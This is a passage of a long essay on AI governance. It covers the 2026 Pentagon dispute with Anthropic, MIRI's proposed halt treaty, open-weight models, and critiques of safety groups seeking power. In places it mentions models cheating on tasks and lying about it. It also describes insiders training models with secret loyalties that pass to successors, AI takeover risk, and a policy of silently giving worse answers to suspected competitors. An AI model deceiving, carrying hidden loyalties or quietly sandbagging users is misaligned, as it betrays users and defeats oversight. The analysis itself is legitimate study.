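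That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from defence work, or might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

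Amodei refused. In his public statement he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

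On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, saying that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Sam Altman had just told OpenAI staff that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026), but the two companies' terms differed.

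| Issue | What Anthropic would accept | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with stated limits |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data (wording added on 2 March) |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
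| Enforcement | Contract terms; Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude | Contract terms, OpenAI's own filters on a cloud-only service, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that this gave it more protection than Anthropic's earlier contract had. That is plausible for enforcement, because OpenAI can monitor what passes through its own servers. The agreement's wording on weapons is weaker, because it depends on the law and the Pentagon's own policies. OpenAI says the agreement fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, but the published text gives a date only for the main weapons directive and elsewhere refers to "applicable" law.

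A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had rejected compromise wording because it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". According to The Decoder, Amodei said in a leaked memo to staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this very suspicious because the phrase covered exactly the use that worried Anthropic most.

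OpenAI's contract soon covered purchased data as well. According to The Decoder, OpenAI strengthened the wording after a backlash from employees and the public. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that the change addressed one of the most contentious issues in the standoff. This is better evidence for a race to the top than the recruitment stories, because the pressure was public and the change followed within days. But the Pentagon may also have been more willing to agree to such wording with a company it wasn't punishing.

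The dispute damaged the kind of cooperation that would have affected the balance of power. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had other suppliers, so a joint refusal by the leading developers would have been much harder for him to overcome. OpenAI instead signed its own deal. It said it wanted to calm the conflict and had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Altman admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei attacked it in the leaked memo, then apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

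The two companies cooperated more reliably when neither had to give up business. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a brief to the court (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). In December the two companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) about weaknesses each had separately found in the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had reported the weaknesses to the government, and both urged a faster move to newer methods.

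The courts have disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August the California court found that this treatment was unlawful retaliation for criticism, and that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once the Pentagon was using it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the Pentagon was entitled to use. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

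Amodei's plan relies on democratic governments as partners and as a check on companies. In this case, the developer and the government each thought the other was claiming a power it should not have. The plan needs a way to settle such conflicts other than a developer's refusal or a government's threat, and for now the courts are slowly working through them.

### Who counts as careful?

Any developer can call itself the careful one, as the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic did. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

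Defenders of the view can reply that outsiders don't have to rely on a developer's assurances. Anthropic publishes its safety policy with a log of changes, so anyone can see what it promised and when those promises changed. In April 2026, for instance, it recorded that it had met two of its safety goals and clarified how it defines one of its danger thresholds. It has also begun giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

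Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require the same access at every frontier developer. The two differ more over how far to trust a company while no such law exists. Without one, the company writes its own commitments and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and outsiders can detect the change but can't prevent it.

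A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its published policies, and Anthropic made a sacrifice when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But if the race to the top works as Amodei describes, being careful also attracts recruits and customers, so a company that cared only about profit might behave the same way. That may be good enough for someone worried mainly about loss of control, who cares about how carefully the company builds its models. Someone worried about power concentration also needs to know how the company would behave once it no longer needed recruits, customers or public goodwill, and inspecting its current conduct can't establish that.

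## The view that no one should build superintelligence yet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods. If MIRI is right, it doesn't matter how a developer would use its power after winning the race to build one. MIRI wants governments to stop all work towards superintelligence until somebody learns how to build it safely.

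Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 with the opposite aim of reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. As MIRI recounted in January 2024, Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong. From about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match what people want.

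### The case for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's argument alongside a draft treaty. A model's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, not from code that developers write line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to say why a model did something or how it would act in a new situation. Developers already fail at easier problems. Users can still talk models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie about it. The hardest problems will probably appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

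Some developers hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may already be misaligned. They accept that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They also note that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even this is unacceptable because other industries guard against much smaller dangers.

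Many people who don't share MIRI's pessimism also want a halt. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. The requirement for public buy-in would apply even to a superintelligence that its makers could control perfectly, so people worried mainly about power concentration could sign too.

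*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the same two conditions. Its endorsers include teachers' and actors' unions, religious groups, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide pause on training more powerful models. The declaration has a separate section on avoiding concentration of power, and its text also appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*.

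In October 2026, online video makers with more than 300 million subscribers between them launched Team Human, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described as a movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* makes that agreement its one demand, but also backs the October 2025 statement and proposes an AI watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

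A 10% risk of catastrophe may be reason enough to halt, but it still matters who builds superintelligence first, because in the other 90% of cases somebody ends up with one that works. Who builds it first matters little only if catastrophe is nearly certain. In the earlier worked example, suppose B rates a safe world led by A at 0.5. Leading instead of A is then worth 0.40 to B if the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but only 0.025 if it is 95%.

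### When help does harm

People who want a halt have to consider how helping a developer would affect the chance of getting one. A safety technique that improves a company's products also helps pay for its next, larger model. An endorsement can persuade a government that the company has the risks under control. Such help may make development safer but also more likely to continue.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an organisation values a safe superintelligence at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a halt at 0.95, because a halt delays the benefits. It thinks a halt has a 20% chance of happening. It could give a developer help that would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points if there is no halt.

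If the organisation puts that risk at 95%, its prospects are worth 0.23 without helping. If it helps, they rise to 0.27 if the chance of a halt stays the same, but fall to about 0.19 if helping cuts that chance to 10%. It should refuse whenever helping would push the chance of a halt below about 15%, even though helping doubles the chance of surviving without a halt.

An organisation that puts the risk at 20% should give the same help even if doing so eliminated any chance of a halt (0.85 against 0.83). Both organisations would prefer a halt and may agree about how the help affects its chances, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is without one.

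The case for refusing is weakest in assuming that refusal affects the chance of a halt, because nobody can measure that effect. A famous scientist's endorsement might change a government's mind, but a small research group's private report of a flaw probably won't, so the argument gives the group little reason to keep quiet.

### Working, sharing and endorsing

Someone who accepts this argument might refuse to work for developers, share research with them or endorse them. The groups that want a halt differ over these choices.

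Most groups that hold this view withhold endorsement from AI developers. The declaration backed by PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute calls for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems, "not industry self-regulation". The Center for AI Safety, which organised the MisAnthropic Statement, has promised to deliver Team Human's signatures to lawmakers. MIRI objects to any developer building superintelligence, however careful, because it thinks nobody knows how to align one. These groups will still use a developer's support when it suits them. For example, Team Human notes on its website that the heads of the four leading AI companies have called for a slowdown.

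MIRI and Conjecture, an AI company in London, have withheld research. Neither singled out developers, and both allowed sharing with people they trusted.

The October 2025 and Team Human statements don't ask anyone to refuse to work for a developer. Some people leave anyway, and Jacob Coxon, the protester who had left Anthropic, may be an example. In 2018 MIRI praised Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as a top-tier researcher working directly on the core problems. MIRI's draft treaty now goes much further than a boycott, since it would outlaw research towards superintelligence everywhere.

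### Research that MIRI and Conjecture kept back

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Its executive director, Nate Soares, called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) explained that MIRI was looking for basic concepts and could not predict what else those concepts would make possible.

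He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but never faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily. A theory of alignment might resemble either one.

Soares also found that worrying about publication made researchers avoid promising ideas. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money, get criticism and help outsiders working on the same problems. MIRI could still share particular findings with groups committed to security and the common good, but it would decide which groups qualified.

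Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's experiment with secrecy was useful if only because it would show what such a step led to, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The experiment has shown less than Clark might have hoped, because the research might have failed under any policy, and the secrecy means outsiders can't easily check what went wrong or reuse what went right. The policy probably also did little to slow the race, since developers were using deep learning, which was not MIRI's focus.

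By 2023 MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about public opinion. MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. MIRI has to publish to persuade governments, and it has made its treaty work public, including in the proceedings of an academic conference.

Conjecture adopted its own *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022, mainly to avoid spreading information that would speed up the arrival of human-level AI. The policy sorted projects into secret, private and public. It gave more detail on handling hazardous information than on recognising it, and left much to the judgement of project leaders and a coordinator.

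The policy was also meant to make cooperation easier. If two organisations follow similar rules, each knows what the other regards as sensitive and who may hear it, so their staff can talk more freely. Conjecture acknowledged that this trust depended mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, later founded ControlAI.

### What developers lose

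If governments don't agree to a halt, developers will carry on, and they will know less about safety if the people most worried about it refuse to help. MIRI's own staff have disagreed about this. Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the institute's announcement that it was turning to policy. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing decision makers inside AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation. Nearly three years later there is still no international halt, so people who refused to help developers while waiting for one have so far given up influence without getting a halt.

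MIRI's draft treaty would also depend on people with experience inside AI companies, since it relies on whistleblowers, on interviews with researchers and on auditors placed in organisations that used to do AI research. A movement without friends in those organisations would probably hear about fewer violations.

### Who would enforce a halt?

A halt would take power from developers and give much of it to whoever stopped them. A halt by one country would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined the pause but there was no global enforcement, it might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that strong enforcement would give careful developers an advantage.

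The draft treaty would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Developers had already trained at least 50 models beyond the higher limit by mid-2025. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, can reach the lower limit in about a week. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it at a monitored site.

These limits alone would not be effective for long. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the lower limit could match one at the higher limit today. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, and forbids countries from funding, teaching or publishing such research.

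A Coalition Technical Body would run this system under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The draft and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describe several limits on their power.

| Power | Limit |
|---|---|
| Setting overall policy | Both Council members must agree |
| Changing the training limits or research bans | Either Council member can veto a change; the Technical Body's director can make urgent changes alone, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them |
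| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Both Council members must agree; no country faces more than 20 inspections a year, and each can reject individual inspectors |
| Attacking a superintelligence project by cyber or military means | Only in an emergency or as a last resort; the attacker must limit the harm, explain itself publicly and stop when the project stops |
| Keeping countries in the treaty | A country can leave with 12 months' notice, though the others may first make sure it can't build superintelligence |

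These rules protect the United States and China from each other much better than they protect anyone else. Other countries could attend Council discussions if invited, but could vote only if the Council admitted them as members. The Council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate, although its members are among the states most able to carry one out.

The vetoes also weaken enforcement, because both members must approve a short-notice inspection and either could block one on its own territory. The draft relies on routine monitoring and each country's intelligence services to make up for this. Removing the vetoes would make cheating harder but would also give the enforcer more power.

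Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because, if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks a superintelligence can be controlled. MIRI thinks control is very unlikely with present methods, so its own main reason for accepting a powerful enforcer has to be the risk of extinction.

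Neither of the proposed enforcers, China and the United States, currently wants that role. In September 2026 China's government dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering" (Wilkins, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*, 2026). According to Tangermann's *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* (2026), President Trump opposed a slowdown because he wanted to beat China. MIRI accepts that the political will is missing and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The new US–Chinese hotline for AI incidents resembles the secure channels MIRI proposes.

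MIRI doesn't want the halt to last forever, and has said that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have had years of success and the world has set up a closely monitored project to proceed cautiously. Governments would then have to decide who ran that project and what would stop its leaders from keeping the power it gave them.

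## The view that advanced AI should be spread among many hands

Many people want several independent groups to have advanced AI so that each can check the others. They prefer this to relying on the leaders of a single project, however closely monitored, but they disagree about how widely to spread the technology. Some want developers to release models for anyone to download. Others want a partly publicly funded research commons where scientists outside the big companies could work on the most capable systems. A more cautious group would keep advanced AI within a few competing projects and hold them all to common rules.

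### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out a fear that supports all three positions. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many people's help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, a small group can seize power with far fewer people's consent.

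One person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize or entrench power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while nobody else had anything comparable.

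The three researchers recommend sharing, but not with everyone. Developers would disclose what their models can do, what rules they train the models to follow and how they use their computing power. Auditors would check the models for secret loyalties. Several independent bodies would have access to capable AI, so that no small group had exclusive use of it. Armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier.

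Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it also helps the government bypass a company that refuses an order, as happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

A coup of this kind could also lead to a loss of control. The plotters would have to give their AI systems a great deal of power, and they couldn't let many people watch what the systems did with it.

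### Releasing models for anyone to download

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, modify and run. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

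The signatories argued that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without paying to train their own, and free customers from reliance on one provider. They also thought openness could make AI safer, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability that they can study and adapt. If the world relies on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure, and it may fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

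They conceded that nobody can recall a model after its release and that modified versions are hard to trace. This weakens their comparison with open-source software, because honest users have good reason to install a published fix, while a criminal who has downloaded a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he doubted that defenders would always benefit from them. He worried that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. He wanted developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed.

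Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. The two sides disagree partly about facts, and the answer may differ from one danger to another. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of finding it, but vaccinating the world would take much longer.

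Keeping a model closed may not delay the spread of its abilities for long. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. If that gap holds, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its newest closed model has about four months to warn others before open-weight models catch up. An American testing law would not by itself stop a Chinese company from releasing a model with the same ability.

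### "Too powerful to centralize"

*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an argument on social media in August 2026 between Amodei and two investors, Gavin Baker and President Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense".

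Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". He compared a regulator for AI to the DMV, the offices where Americans get their driving licences. He expected that models would wait in long queues for approval, and that this would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same constraints. He also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company obtains rules that it can follow easily but smaller competitors can't. In September he said that product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, should hold AI companies accountable instead of an approval system (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming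 a panic".

The US government had already shown how much power a gatekeeper can have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use the company's two newest models. Anthropic responded by disabling one of them, Claude Fable 5, worldwide, as *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) recounts. The restriction was temporary, but Kahn noted that it helped prompt the British government to study what losing access to American models would cost. A country that could run an equally good open model would be less vulnerable to such restrictions.

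Amodei called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one. He wrote that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He pointed out that California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and said he wants stricter tests for the most advanced models than for those catching up. He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because better models need more computing power. Open weights help somewhat, but they shift power towards whoever has the most chips, mostly the frontier developers.

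The exemptions are a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors. They do less to address Sacks's broader worry, because officials who can block a leading model may use that power for political reasons. But liability has gaps too, because courts can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Open release adds another problem. Making developers liable for what others do with modified copies may deter them from releasing anything, but exempting them gives them little legal reason to be careful.

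### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes a position between open release and closed development. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". But he objects to a few private companies deciding who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed.

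Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski thought the real problem was the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, far beyond any university's budget. Konwinski therefore wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a shared institution with frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models, so that researchers can do serious work on frontier AI without joining an AI company. He writes that safety is "error correction", not secrecy, and thinks medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He also credits the internet's success to people who kept its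 basic protocols open when telephone and computer companies had every incentive to close them.

Konwinski admits that the commons could not match the largest developers' budgets, so it probably wouldn't restrain them by competing. It could do more good by training experts who don't work for a developer. For instance, someone outside the developer has to be able to recognise a secret loyalty in a model, and few outsiders now have the means to look for one.

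A commons would also need gatekeepers, since somebody would have to decide which researchers could use a model capable of helping design a virus. Konwinski doesn't say who that would be. If the models came from private companies, those companies could take them back.

### One project or several?

Governments could instead merge the leading developers into one supervised project. The 2013 race model supports this, since having fewer teams usually lowers the risk. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Davidson and Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, examines the idea and uses "Western" to mean roughly "American".

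A single project would have no Western rival to overtake it, so it could more easily stop to fix a safety problem. By pooling computing power, it might also get further ahead of China and have more time to spare. It would have fewer systems to protect from theft, and the government could give it the strongest security available. Some readers of the essay thought this security advantage was decisive, because a thief who wants the technology only has to steal it from the least secure project.

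Davidson and Hadshar were less sure of these benefits. Regulation could restrain several competing projects, and competition gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems. China might respond to a merger of American projects by speeding up and trying harder to steal the technology. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

Davidson and Hadshar were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. Competition also pushes them to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and it would probably work closely with one government under one president. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but Davidson and Hadshar had seen nothing that would reliably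 stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

Their best guess was that merging would do more harm than good, though they called the question very uncertain. They thought the design of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. With several projects, a central body could decide whether anyone may train a much more capable model. The leading project could be required to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. A single project could be limited to training and testing models, which private companies would then adapt and sell.

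Several readers objected that this conclusion depends on AI takeover being unlikely, because who owns an AI system matters only if people can control it. One reader added that every extra project is another chance to build something catastrophic. If five projects each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. It would be closer to 5% if they all used the same methods and so succeeded or failed together.

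Davidson and Hadshar did consider AI takeover, but they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and had not modelled the trade-off. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much that estimate matters. Suppose that a small group seizing permanent power is as bad as an AI takeover, and that the chance of such a seizure, if there is no AI takeover, is 15% with one project and 5% with several. Suppose also that having several projects makes an AI takeover 1.4 times as likely.

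| Takeover risk with one project | Chance of avoiding both disasters with one project | Chance with several projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 82% |
| 40% | 51% | 42% |

With these assumptions, one project is the better choice when its takeover risk is above about 21%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the danger of a coup but disagree about a merger.

### Different kinds of openness

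"Openness" can mean publishing a safety technique, a model's test scores, its source code or its developer's plans. Bostrom (2017) considered these separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* and reached different conclusions about them.

| What a developer is open about | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risks | Outsiders can improve them and correct the developer's optimism | Could reveal other sensitive information | Clearly good if little else leaks out |
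| Capabilities and expected progress | Society and governments can prepare | May intensify a race | Mixed |
| Science and source code | Less chance that a small group monopolises AI | More competitors close to the lead | Good in the near term, probably harmful near the end of a race |
| Goals and governance | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims | Few | Generally good |

Open science and source code could leave the leading team without the time it needs to be careful. Bostrom gave the example of a safety measure that takes six months to build and test after the AI is otherwise finished. In a close race, a team that spends those six months may lose its lead to someone less careful. The four-month gap between closed and open-weight models would already be too short for such a measure.

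One solution is for developers to become less open as AI advances, as Sutskever planned for OpenAI. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer free to stop publishing hasn't credibly promised to share advanced AI, and such a promise was a main reason to want openness. Meta, the company most closely associated with open-weight models, released its first closed model in April 2026, according to AI Central.

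He also doubted that AI systems would keep each other in check if there were many of them. Several human species once lived alongside each other, and competition among modern humans did little to protect the other species. Open development could also lead developers to copy the same design, including its flaws.

Openness about goals can also lower enmity, because competitors may see that they would benefit from a developer's success.

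### Private sharing and dangerous findings

People who want to spread power have reason to be suspicious when large developers exchange safety information privately, as they do through the Frontier Model Forum. If five companies share a technique only with each other, all five gain an advantage over everyone else. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are exchanging warnings or protecting their position. Publishing the technique would help small developers too and let independent researchers check it.

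But some findings are too dangerous to publish straight away. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish them without immediate harm to anyone. Publishing a working attack on the encryption banks rely on would help thieves before the banks could respond.

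A finder can reduce this conflict by privately warning everyone who needs to fix the flaw, including small developers, and publishing the details once they have had time to fix it. This works for a closed model because its developer can repair the only version in use. It works much less well for an open-weight model because people may keep running the flawed version for years.

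## The view that no safety organisation should be trusted with dominance

A warning system needs someone to decide who gets the warnings, a research commons needs gatekeepers, and a halt needs an enforcer. Safety organisations often seek this kind of influence, and some critics think they should not have too much of it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo argued that the safety community provokes resistance by accumulating power, even when it does so for good reasons. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, supported the movement and offered the essay as constructive criticism.

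### Why good intentions don't prevent a backlash

Ngo calls the safety community "structurally power-seeking", by which he means that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever people's reasons for doing them. Safety organisations raise a lot of money, seek influence inside governments and companies, and try to shape the values of AI systems. They recruit students, favour people who worry about AI for jobs and grants, and try to stop the release of some research and model weights.

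Any group that wants to achieve something seeks some power. Ngo thinks the safety community seeks it more than most other advocacy groups do, partly because it judges actions by their results, and power helps with almost any result. Many of its members also expect the rest of the world to act too late, so they feel that somebody needs a central plan. The community has also relied more on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and its subject is abstract.

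He then argues that people defend themselves against those who seek power. An outsider can't easily tell a sincere organisation from a selfish one when both do the same things, so people often judge a proposal by who would gain from it. Ngo thinks this habit is useful, because people who want power often invent good arguments for it afterwards. In the earlier worked example, B may be unable to check A's claim that sharing a technique would lower the chance of catastrophe, but B can see that sharing would help A win and may refuse for that reason alone.

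Ngo's examples of the backlash include public criticism of developers for not releasing models and of billionaires for funding so much of the field. AI ethicists asked whose values AI systems would follow, and accelerationists, who want faster progress in AI, built a movement around open-source models. Ngo doesn't think safety organisations should avoid criticism at all costs, but damage to their reputation accumulates and encourages an "us vs them" attitude that makes it harder to find out what is true.

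His last claim is that these strategies will become riskier. Someone who takes advanced AI seriously before others do can invest money and build contacts that will bring much more power later. But once everyone sees that AI matters, people who are very good at winning power struggles will compete for it too. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this prediction. Anthropic had gained influence by supplying the government with AI, and then faced an opponent that could ban it from federal work.

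### What Ngo would do instead

Ngo recommends putting more effort into legitimacy. Safety organisations could inform the public, or design ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. Outsiders are less likely to see such work as a bid for control.

He also wants more emphasis on general competence. As the dangers become more obvious, it will matter less whether decision-makers worried about AI early and more whether they can respond sensibly in a confusing crisis. A funder who agreed might support a capable official with no particular views on AI over a less capable one who shared the funder's fears.

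In a later addition, which he thought might be the most important point in practice, Ngo warned against believing it is your job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone whose plan has to succeed will want to control anybody who might spoil it. Those people resist, the planner becomes more worried and seeks more control, and the resistance grows. Ngo suggested instead making contributions that improve the odds if the rest of the world cooperates.

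MIRI had a policy of keeping research private and choosing which groups were trustworthy enough to see it. This was power-seeking in Ngo's sense, even though MIRI wanted to prevent a disaster. Outsiders would have had less reason to be suspicious if MIRI had let somebody else choose the recipients, or had published whatever was safe to publish.

### Objections to Ngo

Ngo disclosed that he worked at OpenAI and said the company had not reviewed the essay. But he gave companies only a short paragraph, in which he agreed that they seek power too and said people already expect it of them. OpenAI was trying to build the most powerful technology in history, and much of what Ngo describes as power-seeking is an attempt to restrain companies like OpenAI. His advice may still be good, but anyone deciding whether to follow it also has to consider that developers will gain power if campaigners hold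 back and developers don't.

The comparison with other advocacy groups is weakly supported as well. Environmental organisations also raise money, lobby, recruit students and ask for laws that would change whole industries. Ngo gives plausible reasons why the safety community might be different, but he doesn't measure the difference.

Taking power is also different from asking someone else to use it. MIRI's draft treaty would give a great deal of power to the United States and China and none directly to MIRI. But people who write rules often end up advising on them or helping to run them, so it isn't unreasonable for outsiders to be suspicious.

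A later reviewer of Ngo's essay accepted its facts but thought it had little practical value. The reviewer thought American politics would make AI safety a partisan issue as soon as enough voters cared about it, however modestly safety organisations behaved. Campaigners would then have to choose between staying out of party politics and getting the attention they need to pass laws. If the reviewer is right, legitimacy is much harder to earn than Ngo suggested.

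### The MisAnthropic Statement

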